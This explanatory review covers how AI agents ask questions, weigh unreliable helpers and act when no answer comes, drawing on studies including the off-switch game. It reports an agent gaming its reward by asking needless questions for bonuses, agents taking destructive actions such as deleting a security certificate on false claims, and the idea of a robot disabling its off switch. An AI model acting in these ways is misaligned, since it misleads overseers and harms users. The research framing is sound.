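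Suppose the instruction is "find Mary's toy" and the source replies "Mary's toy is the blue ball". The reply goes into the relevant group because it shares "Mary's toy" with the instruction. "The blue ball is in the red suitcase" also goes there because it shares "blue ball" with the first reply. "I don't know" shares nothing with the instruction or the earlier replies, so it goes into a group that the agent never reads. The threshold for overlap needs some care, since "Tim's toy is the green ball" also shares several words with the first reply.

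The notebook also limits what the agent can ask. The adjectives and nouns in its questions must come from the relevant group, so at the start it can ask about Mary's toy but not about Tim's. Once it has read the first reply, it can ask about the blue ball.

Finally, the agent earns a bonus during training for each new relevant fact:

bonus = β if the reply is in the relevant group now and was not there before, and 0 otherwise

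Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. A repeated question earns nothing, and neither does an "I don't know".

### What the notebook achieved

Liu and colleagues compared this agent with one that could not ask and with one that could ask but had no notebook, word limits or bonus. They also tested all three in a text-based cooking game.

| Task | Cannot ask | Can ask, no other changes | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
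| Object in Box | 50.5% | 49.8% | 100.0% |
| Avoid tiles of a dangerous colour | 68.3% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Find the key that opens a door | 99.7% | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Object in Box and dangerous tiles together | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| Collect two ingredients | 24.0% | 13.7% | 61.9% |
| Collect two ingredients and cut them correctly | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Object in Box, both of the simpler agents did no better than guessing between two suitcases.

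The middle column shows that letting an agent ask questions can make it perform worse. The agent that could ask scored 14 points lower than the one that could not when looking for a key, and 10 points lower when collecting ingredients. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of actions it had to try out and the lack of anything to help it use the replies. In the tasks where they examined its questions, it had learned not to ask any. Scores varied widely between training runs, so chance may explain part of the drop. Over-reliance on the source does not explain it, because the source never failed. The extra options seem to have made the task harder to learn.

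The parts of the full agent also depended on one another. Across five tasks, the full agent succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on average. Average success fell to 76.4 percent without the notebook, 87.9 percent without the limit on words, and 74.1 percent without the bonus. In Object in Box, removing any one of the three reduced success to about 50 percent, and a relevance check did not help an agent that had not learned to ask the right questions.

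The agent failed at longer tasks. Its success rate never passed 5 percent when a task combined three of the simpler ones, and it was zero when a task combined four. The agent also handled new combinations poorly. After training on other pairs of tasks, it succeeded only 22.1 percent of the time on the task that combined suitcases and tiles, and it asked more questions than it needed.

In the hardest cooking game, the agent never succeeded even though its training reward kept rising. Liu and colleagues suspect that it was asking question after question to collect bonuses. Finishing a dish earned a reward of 1 and each new fact earned 0.1, so learning ten facts would earn as much as finishing a dish. The agent gets the bonus for learning any new fact related to the task, even one it doesn't need.

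### What word overlap misses

Liu and colleagues' source always answers, never makes a mistake and phrases its facts in a fixed way. They did not test the agent with a source that differs in any of these ways, but the notebook's design shows what would go wrong.

A person might answer the question about Mary's toy with "Look inside the red one." The agent needs this answer but would not read it, because it shares no words with the instruction. The agent could not ask a follow-up question about "the red one" either, because "red" would not be in the relevant group. The notebook would also hide the complaint about the coffee machine from the parcel robot, even in a building where only the east corridor has a coffee machine.

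But "Mary's toy is in the green suitcase" goes into the relevant group whether or not it is true, and it even gets the bonus. If it is false, the agent opens the wrong suitcase and loses.

A current language model could handle the first problem, since it can recognize an answer phrased in unfamiliar words. The second problem would remain, because a false reply can be just as relevant as a true one.

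### Rewarding a question for its answer

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues developed, judges a question by what its answer achieves. During training, a language model can ask a simulated user up to three questions before it answers. A second copy of the model, which training does not change, serves as a reference. It scores each question by how much the user's reply helps it predict the correct answer:

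gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

Suppose the reference model gives the correct figure in the financial table a probability of 0.10 without the reply and 0.40 with it. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the user only repeats the original question, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the gain is close to zero. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 to get the reward.

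The reference model must stay fixed, or the standard for a good question would shift during training. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, its answers became much worse.

A model that never asks can't earn this reward, so CIGAsk adds another at the end of each conversation. The model gains 0.3 if the user's request was ambiguous and it asked something. It loses 0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous request or asked about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing. If p is the probability that a request is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3 · (2p − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3 · p. By itself, this reward favours asking whenever p is above one third.

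Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial tables and texts, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The answer score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
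| Chooses for itself, without training | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Learned from example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for ambiguity | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

The untrained model did worse when told to ask first than when it answered at once. When it could choose, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. The reward for ambiguity affected how often the model asked far more than the reward for gain did. The reward for gain made its questions more useful. When the model asked a question, the answer score was 0.768 with that reward and 0.700 without it. These figures come from single training runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

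CIGAsk still asks more needless questions than useful ones. About 16 percent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, the model would ask questions on about 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones in every hundred. But when Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B in the same way, it asked questions on 81.3 percent of ambiguous requests and only 3.1 percent of clear ones.

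### The user CIGAsk assumes

The simulated user in these tests is GPT-4o, which is given the user's intended meaning. Its instructions are to reveal only the one detail that the model asks about, push back on vague questions and point out irrelevant ones. These instructions probably exaggerate the advantage of precise questions, because many people would mention the year if they were just asked for more context.

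Li and colleagues also tried a much weaker simulated user, Qwen2.5-3B. Only one of the eight replies they checked about ambiguous requests matched the intended meaning. In one case the user meant the first to the second quarter but answered "Fiscal Year 2019". With this user, the answer score in conversations with questions fell from 0.768 to 0.536, and the model asked about only 46.2 percent of ambiguous requests.

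The overall score was 0.677, above the 0.581 of the version that learned from examples and never asked. CIGAsk therefore still performed reasonably well, partly by asking less. But the method does not train the model to examine replies. Calculating the gain requires the correct answer, which is available only during training, so the finished model has no score it could use to detect an off-task or false reply.

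The limits on the gain also make the method lenient towards questions that get unreliable answers. A very helpful reply adds 0.6, but a very misleading one subtracts only 0.15. A question that gets each kind half the time would still average 0.225, before the training method compares it with other questions.

### Asking only when the answer could matter

A question can reduce uncertainty without leading to a better decision. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, therefore choose questions by how much the answers would improve the result. Dong and colleagues had already done this for questions with a fixed list of answers, and their method matched or beat carefully tuned alternatives in tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking. The newer method, REVOIR, allows free conversation and needs no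 training:

1. A language model lists several guesses at what the user means. It rates how well each one fits the conversation from 0 to 10, then scales the ratings into weights that add up to one.
2. It proposes several questions and predicts how the user would reply to each of them under each guess.
3. For each predicted reply, it revises the weights and estimates how good its answer to the user would then be.
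4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

The two values in the last step are

value of asking = Σ wₙ · [R(bₙ) − cost of the reply] − cost of the question

value of answering = R(b)

Here wₙ is the weight of guess n, R(b) is the expected score of an answer under the current belief b, minus a penalty for reading it, and bₙ is the belief after the reply predicted for guess n. Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, and the penalty grows steadily for longer ones.

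Some users will correct a wrong answer, which makes answering a way to get information too. REVOIR then adds another term to the value of answering:

(1 − w_max) · Σ wₙ · [R(bₙ′) − cost of the correction]

where w_max is the weight of the likeliest guess and bₙ′ is the belief after the correction.

One test question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. Suppose the agent gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6, the 1994 remake 0.3 and a 1973 television film 0.1. A correct answer scores 1, and all messages are short enough to avoid a penalty. Naming the actor from 1947 has an expected score of 0.6, while asking which version the user means leads to a score of 1, so the agent asks. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the expected score for answering first rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Asking then has no advantage, and the agent answers at once.

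### Fewer questions, better breakfasts

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated household robot that makes breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. These are the results for people whose preferences the robot had not seen before:

| Robot | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
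| Trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did about as well as the robot that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions. The examples added another 6.5 points, presumably because they showed the robot what people tend to like.

REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it represented its belief about preferences. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Other versions gave weights to complete lists of preferences, and without examples they satisfied only 33.0 to 36.4 percent of preferences. A simpler robot that decided for itself when to ask, without calculating what a question was worth, reached 36.8 percent, so the calculation did not help when the belief behind it was poor.

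The benefit was smaller in a test with ambiguous factual questions. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 out of 1 when it answered immediately, 0.537 after about two questions and 0.553 after an average of 5.6. A version that tried only to reduce its uncertainty asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. There was little room for improvement, since even a model that was given the correct answer and reworded it scored only 0.619.

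More reasoning did not improve GPT-5.4-mini's judgement about when to ask questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased its reasoning effort and let the model decide whether to ask, it asked very few questions. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

Sometimes an agent can cover several possibilities in one answer instead of asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing actors from four versions. When the model did some reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that involved asking. It helped that the scoring did not penalize long answers, but a user might well prefer a short list to a question. An agent can't do this when it has to pick one option, such as which suitcase to open.

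### The user REVOIR assumes

REVOIR's predictions assume a user who either answers the question or calls it irrelevant, and who is never absent or distracted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this assumption by making the simulated user REVOIR questioned reply 20 percent of the time with a remark such as "I don't remember exactly." With two Llama models, REVOIR still gave the best answers of all the methods when its first answer was final. As the researchers raised the share of such replies in steps to 90 percent for the smaller model, REVOIR's performance held up, while agents that decided for themselves when to ask got visibly worse.

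The rating step helps to explain this. A reply that neither supports nor contradicts a guess should get a rating of 5, and if every guess gets a 5, none gains on the others. An ideal belief update treats an off-task reply the same way. Unlike the notebook, the rating depends on the reply's meaning, so unfamiliar wording should matter less. However, the rating instructions also call for a penalty when a reply is unrelated to a guess. The penalty does no harm if it lowers all the guesses equally, but a remark about a coffee machine could shift the belief if it sounds closer to one guess than to another.

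The result at 90 percent is less impressive than it seems. Asking had raised the smaller model's score by only about four points at these settings, so the model had little to lose. Each reply was also useless at random, independently of the others, so an agent that used all ten of its permitted questions would still have a 65 percent chance of at least one proper answer. But a real person who is not paying attention to one question is unlikely to pay attention to the next.

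REVOIR also doesn't learn when its user is unhelpful. Like Dong and colleagues' method, it calculates the value of each question as if the user were certain to answer, so it may keep questioning someone who rarely does. Combining REVOIR with an estimate of how often the user gives a usable reply, like the one the office robot keeps for each occupant, would correct this.

### Good questions and poor answers

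Even a well-chosen question may get a vague or inconsistent reply. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on ambiguous questions with simulated users who were cooperative, vague or contradictory. It measured how much of the possible benefit of asking the user questions each model missed, after accounting for the drawbacks of asking. A score of 0 means the model did as well as a strong reference strategy, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately.

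| Model | User | Correct meaning found | Turns | Benefit missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 67.1% | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 77.4% | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.5 | 0.85 |

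Both models found the correct meaning almost as often with difficult users as with cooperative ones, but needed more turns. With a contradictory user, Qwen's questions had no net benefit. This is partly because Ta and colleagues penalize the model for each vague or contradictory reply from the user, which it could not always have prevented.

An agent that keeps getting unhelpful replies also has to work out whether the problem is its questions or its helper. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which one model has just enough yes-or-no questions to identify a target that another model knows. With 1,024 candidates, the guessing model gets ten questions, so each question has to split the remaining candidates in half. A question whose answer is yes for only a fifth of them provides 0.72 bits of information instead of 1. After ten such questions,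 about seven candidates would remain on average.

Across six models, those whose questions provided more information won more often, with a correlation of 0.88. But two models that both got "yes" 49 percent of the time won 82 and 72 percent of their games, so an even split between "yes" and "no" answers did not guarantee success. A low share of "yes" replies can mean that the questions are too narrow, in which case the agent should ask broader ones, or that the helper is saying "no" when the answer is "yes". In the second case, better questions won't help unless the agent can also detect wrong answers.

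## Can an agent recognise a bad answer?

An agent can learn how reliable its helper is only if it can tell when an answer is wrong. Checking whether an answer is relevant misses answers that are relevant but false. Comparing an answer with the agent's own belief is risky because, if the helper says "west" while the agent thinks it is in the east corridor, either of them may be mistaken.

### Two explanations for the same answers

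Over several weeks, the parcel robot asks one occupant many times which corridor it is in. The answer "east" means the robot is in the east corridor if the occupant always tells the truth, but in the west corridor if the occupant always says the opposite. Any series of answers fits both explanations, so the robot can't tell which is right by collecting more answers. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

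Partly reliable helpers raise the same problem. If the robot is in the east corridor on a share β of occasions and the helper's accuracy is η, then

P("east") = β · η + (1 − β) · (1 − η)

Replacing β with 1 − β and η with 1 − η leaves the result unchanged. For example, if the robot is in the east corridor 60 percent of the time, a helper who is right 80 percent of the time says "east" 56 percent of the time. If the robot is there 40 percent of the time, a helper who is right 20 percent of the time also says "east" 56 percent of the time.

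The robot needs other information to choose between the explanations. It could start with an assumption about people, as the agent in the chase did when it inferred its helper's type from a list that included no deliberate liars. But answers alone can't correct such an assumption. Suppose the robot has no idea where it is, and starts out 90 percent sure that its helper always tells the truth and 10 percent sure that its helper always lies. After a thousand answers, those percentages will be the same.

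The robot's sensors can change its trust in the helper, sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that the helper is truthful. It is in the west corridor, but its sensors make it 90 percent sure that it is in the east one. The helper truthfully says "west". The robot calculates a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 that the helper is truthful and the corridor is west, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 that the helper is lying and the corridor is east. These are equal, so its trust falls from 90 to 50 percent because of the sensor error.

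Outcomes are better evidence. After a delivery, the robot knows which corridor it was in and can check the helper's answer. If it starts out considering the helper equally likely to be right 80% or 20% of the time, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, so three correct answers in a row make the odds 64 to 1. A camera that reads room signs could provide the same evidence before the robot turns. A robot with several helpers can also compare their answers.

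A similar problem arises when an AI system tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Someone who orders tea may want tea, or may want coffee and choose badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from how they plan. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, so the system needs assumptions that it cannot get from observation. Preferring simpler rules would not help the parcel robot either, because "always true" and "always false" are equally simple.

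### Confidently wrong

An agent that assumes its helper is right can become more certain of something false with every observation. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, studied this in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. The agent can see what an expert wins, but not which machine the expert plays. A trusting agent assumes that the expert always plays the best one. After seeing the expert's result y, it updates its belief in each possible world θ in proportion to

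P(θ) · P(y | θ, best machine in θ)

The danger is easy to see with two machines and two possible worlds, which the agent at first considers equally likely.

| | Machine A pays out | Machine B pays out |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 90% of the time | 60% of the time |
| World 2 | 40% of the time | 60% of the time |

The agent is in world 1, where A is better, but the expert always plays B and wins 12 times out of 20. The agent assumes the expert is playing the best machine, so it expects the expert to win 90 percent of the time in world 1 and 60 percent in world 2. It becomes 99.8 percent confident that it is in world 2, so it plays B too. B wins 60 percent of the time in both worlds, so playing it gives the agent almost no reason to try A.

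Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe such an agent as "confidently wrong". Whether this happens depends on how often the expert chooses badly. In the example, the agent would eventually settle on the right world if the expert played A more than about 58 percent of the time, and on the wrong world if the expert played A less often. Occasional mistakes by the expert slow the agent's learning but do not ultimately lead it to the wrong conclusion.

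The trust rule that Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose has two parts. First, the agent keeps a joint belief about the world and about the expert's habits. If π(a) is the probability that the expert plays machine a, then

P(y | θ, π) = Σₐ π(a) · P(y | θ, a)

Twelve wins out of 20 may now come from world 2, or from world 1 with a poor expert. If the agent initially treats every mix of the two machines as equally likely, its belief in world 2 rises only to about 61 percent.

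Second, the agent estimates how much the expert's next result would reduce its uncertainty about which machine is best. It makes the same estimate for its own next play and learns from whichever source is more informative. In the example, one play of machine A would be very informative, because a win would more than double the odds of world 1 and a loss would divide them by six.

The researchers tested the rule with 500 possible worlds, 20 options, and an expert who chose the best option half the time and a random one otherwise. When the expert's results could help identify the world, the trusting agent kept losing reward, while the agent with the trust rule learned to rely on its own results. Ignoring the expert is safer than naive trust, but the agent gives up whatever it could have learned from someone who was right about half the time.

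The rule also assumes that the expert cannot invent results. The expert may play a bad machine, but the agent still sees a real payout from that machine. A person who answers in words can say anything, so an agent that relies on spoken answers would need its own outcomes to supply the real results.

### Reversing a liar's answers

Several helpers can give an agent a standard of comparison, as long as most of them are honest. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, applied this idea to robots that learn what to do from people's preferences. A helper watches two clips of a robot and says which is better. From many such answers, the method learns a reward function R, which scores the robot's behaviour, and a trust weight α for each helper. The probability that a helper prefers clip i to clip j is

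P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

If clip i scores 2 points higher than the other clip, a helper with α = 1 prefers it 88 percent of the time, one with α = 0 does so half the time, and one with α = −1 does so 12 percent of the time. The helper with α = −1 is as informative as the one with α = 1, because the method can reverse its answers. The helper with α = 0 answers at random, so reversing its answers doesn't help.

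Training raises a helper's weight, α, when the helper's answers agree with the current reward function, R, and lowers it when they disagree. But changing the sign of R and of every α leaves the formula's result the same, so the data fit equally well when the reward function is reversed, honest helpers are classed as liars and liars are classed as honest. A robot that used the reversed reward function would learn to do the opposite of what people wanted.

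Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The first training step then works roughly like a vote, and later steps strengthen the majority's view. They compared this with starting from large random reward values, and counted how often the learned reward pointed the right way over 200 runs with four simulated helpers.

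| Helpers | Large random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

The last row confirms their warning that the roles can swap. When most helpers give reversed answers, the method with the zero start always treats those answers as correct and reverses the one honest helper's answers. The first two rows show that a reward function that happens to start out pointing the wrong way can make honest helpers look like liars, even when they are in the majority. With ten helpers, the zero start succeeded in about 99 percent of runs when reliable helpers outnumbered reversed ones and in about half when the numbers were equal. An agent with a single helper has no majority to compare against, so this procedure would accept the helper's answers as correct.

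The method worked well in simulated robot control when three helpers were reliable and one gave reversed answers. A robot arm learning to sweep an object into a hole succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when it learned from the true reward. A method that gave all helpers equal weight hardly ever succeeded. In a walking task with 500 comparisons to learn from, replacing a helper who answered at random with one who gave reversed answers raised the robot's average score from 263 to 533, because the reversed answers contained usable information. Each of these averages comes from only five runs.

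The method can make use of a liar's answers, by reversing them, only if the liar is consistent. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a helper who gave the opposite answer only some of the time, the method gave that helper a weight near zero or slightly above it, so it could ignore the helper but not make use of the lies. Reversing answers also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. The researchers point out that someone who consistently disagrees may simply have different values, and the method would then turn a legitimate preference into its opposite.

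The agent doesn't need a majority if the task provides its own rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes a method that estimates each trainer's consistency while the agent learns from both feedback and rewards. The method learned almost as fast as a version that knew the true consistency, and it could use feedback from adversarial trainers. But because it keeps one average per trainer, it would miss someone who becomes unreliable only in certain situations.

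### Agreement is a poor test

In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that used its own choices to judge advice. The agent had to find an object in a maze that resembled the video game *Minecraft*. It lost a point for each step and gained 100 for picking up the object. A simulated adviser could recommend a move, and the agent used two checks to decide whether to follow it.

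The confidence check made the agent listen to the adviser more when its own predictions were poor. The agent always passed this check when its prediction error was the highest so far, and passed about 30 percent of the time when the error was 1 percent of that. The consensus check made the agent listen more when the adviser's recent recommendations had matched its own choices. The weakness of this second check is that an agent that is wrong will disagree with good advice. With a perfect adviser, adding the consensus check slightly slowed the agent's learning.

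When the adviser was right only half the time, which Lin and colleagues treat as random feedback, the agent performed about as well as the baseline agent, which had no adviser. The random advice did no lasting damage partly because the agent could still learn from its rewards, and partly because the researchers tested it without the adviser after each training session. The agent in the chase did much worse with random advice because it was still following that advice during the test.

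Lin and colleagues add that the result gives some idea of how their agent would handle silence, since the agent can interpret a lack of feedback as wrong feedback. The comparison is loose, because their inaccurate adviser could repeatedly tell the agent to walk into a wall, whereas a silent one would leave the agent to choose for itself.

### Language models that could have checked

Language-model agents often have a tool that could settle whether a user is right, but they don't always use it. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*. They had one language model play a customer while another repeatedly rewrote the customer's way of communicating to make the agent fail more often. Other models rejected versions of the customer that invented facts or made the task impossible.

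One of the six main kinds of failure was trusting unverified reports. A customer described a device's state vaguely or inaccurately, and the agent accepted the description although it had a diagnostic tool that would have shown the true state. The agent then tried to fix the wrong problem or closed the case too early. This happened especially when customers gave few details or did not correct the agent's mistaken assumptions.

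The customers this search found lowered GPT-5.4's scores in all 12 settings, by 6 to 34 points. In telephone and internet support, its score fell from 81.5 to 56.2 percent. Across seven agents and four kinds of task, the median drop was 23 points. These figures include every kind of failure, so they don't show how much of the drop came from trusting inaccurate reports. The drop depended on which model played the customer. When two other models played the same customers, the support score fell by only 4 to 5 points.

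The failures seem to be real. Human reviewers checked 150 of them, judged 148 of the tasks valid and identified a specific error by the agent in 143. To classify the failures, Xie and colleagues compared 139 pairs of conversations. In each pair, GPT-5.4 succeeded with an ordinary customer and failed with a difficult one. They chose these pairs for diagnosis, so the comparison shows which behaviours and errors occur together, but not how common they are or whether one causes the other.

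Agents do better when they can already see the contradicting evidence. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", while the folder's record showed that it contained one item. The table covers 27 agents that usually acted when the claim was true.

| Request | Acts when the folder is empty | Acts when it contains an item |
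|---|---|---|
| Does not mention whether it is empty | 83% | 67% |
| Says that it is empty | 95% | 28% |

The false statement made these agents more careful because they could compare it with the record. They could see a sign of trouble without first having to decide to run a separate diagnosis, which the support agents had to do. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never acted on a false claim of this kind.

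A false claim can also have the opposite effect. In another test, the user asked to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search results showed one reservation but gave a total of two. When the user falsely added that there was only one, 18 of the older agents cancelled it in 78 percent of runs, up from 65 percent without the claim. The agents rarely opened the second reservation in either case.

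An agent can use a tool to check an answer, but an unreliable tool can mislead it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests in which researchers corrupted the results of web searches, code and other language models. Agents often adopted the false results, even when they had given the correct answer without the tool. Sometimes they questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced this overreliance and largely preserved accuracy when the tool was right. But if an agent checks one doubtful source against another and they disagree, it still has to decide which to believe.

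### When no check can settle the matter

Some errors leave no trace that an agent could find. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup the agent may use returns the same results in two situations, the agent must be equally likely in both to act before asking its first question. More careful instructions can reduce that likelihood, but only by the same amount in both situations. When the search showed only the first of two matching reservations and gave no hint of the second, the newest models cancelled the first in 93 to 100 percent of runs.

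Changing what an agent can look up can keep it from acting on the wrong account. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to shop tasks from τ-bench. When the search returned the wrong customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then replaced the search with one that requires the user's street and returns an account only if the street matches. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the second customer. This check still relies on the helper, because the user has to know the street and give it truthfully.

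An agent that can't check a claim may also give in to it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 models work that was already correct and then falsely blamed it for a later problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would disprove the accusation were in outside systems the models couldn't reach. The best response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The models damaged the work in up to 60 percent of runs.

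In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found no replacement available and recognized that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but it did so anyway. Mao and colleagues found that stronger models often did damage after finding the evidence that supported the existing work. These models needed a rule against making harmful changes based on an unsupported claim more than they needed a better estimate of the accuser's reliability. When the researchers added a control that could block such changes, harm fell by 74 percent. The control used signals from the benchmark itself, so it may be less effective elsewhere.

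### How far checking can replace trust

An agent can most easily rely on checking instead of trust when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. If a helper says that a key is in drawer 17 of 50, the agent can open that drawer in one step, whereas searching at random would take about 25. A false answer wastes only one step, so the agent hardly needs to know how honest the helper is. But the agent can't verify in the same way whether a shop's owner wants customers to combine two discounts.

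When checking an answer takes time or effort, an agent can use its trust in the helper to decide whether to check. If the parcel robot hears "east" from a helper who is right 80 percent of the time, reading a room sign would raise its expected reward from 7.1 to 10, so the check is worth up to 2.9. If the helper is right 99 percent of the time, the check is worth only 0.13.

An experiment could measure how much trust adds to checking. Each agent would work with the same helper on a long series of tasks, and each task would depend on one fact that the helper supplies. The experimenter would vary the share of facts that the agent could look up, from none to all, and charge a fixed price for each lookup. Some helpers would always be right, some would answer at random, and some would always be wrong. The experiment would compare five agents:

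- one that cannot ask for help
- one that checks every answer it can and believes the rest
- one that never checks but learns the helper's reliability from the results of its tasks
- one that both checks and estimates reliability
- one that knows the helper's true reliability from the start

The difference between the second and fourth agents would show what estimating a helper's reliability adds to checking answers. If the difference disappeared once half the facts could be looked up, designers could put most of their effort into better tools. Agents would still need to judge their helpers if it lasted until nearly all the facts could be looked up.

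The most important test would use a helper who is truthful about facts that the agent can check and lies about the rest. The fourth agent applies what it learns from checked answers to unchecked ones, so this helper would earn its trust and then mislead it. The agent could discover the lies only from the results of its tasks. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to this design, since it varies both the records and the user's claims. But its users have no track record, so the agents cannot learn whom to trust.

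## What to do when no usable answer comes

If nobody answers when the parcel robot asks which corridor it is in, it can turn left on its best guess, wait where it is, or try another door. An agent whose work a person will read, such as a travel planner, can also make an assumption, state it, and carry on. The best choice depends largely on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

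### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether a planned action would help. The action is worth U to the person, and only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

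The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring then never lowers the expected result, and it raises the result whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, because the person's decision gives the robot free information about U.

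The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person decides at random, deferring is a mixture of acting and stopping, so it can't do better than the better of the two. If the robot already knows U, deferring can at best match the robot's own choice, and it does worse if the person might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

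Most people fall between these extremes. The researchers therefore also consider a person who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's worth, U, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain, and less when the person's decisions depend little on U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

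The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer can't fix this simply by making the robot as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. The game assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

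### An illustration with silence

The person in the off-switch game always responds. The following example, with invented figures, adds silence.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 6, because the judge allows only the good actions. If the judge errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

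0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.4 · e · 10 = 6 − 10e

which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. A judge who errs 10 percent of the time is worth consulting, since deferring yields 5. If this judge is silent with probability q and the agent treats silence as refusal, deferring yields 5 · (1 − q). That beats acting without asking while silence is rarer than 60 percent.

The agent could instead act on its own guess when it hears nothing. It would then average 5 − 3q, which is never below 2. That average assumes the agent is right that a good result has a probability of 0.6. If the true probability is 0.4, the agent loses 2 on average each time it acts after silence, and would lose nothing by stopping. An agent that treats silence as permission can also get its way by asking when nobody is there. A designer who distrusts the agent's estimates therefore has a reason to treat silence as refusal,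 even when those estimates favour acting.

The best response also depends on how large the loss could be. In the table, the other figures stay the same and the judge errs 10 percent of the time.

| Possible loss | Judge says yes | Silence | Judge says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.7 | Act | Act | Act |
| 1.7 to 15 | Act | Act | Stop |
| 15 to 135 | Act | Stop | Stop |
| Over 135 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

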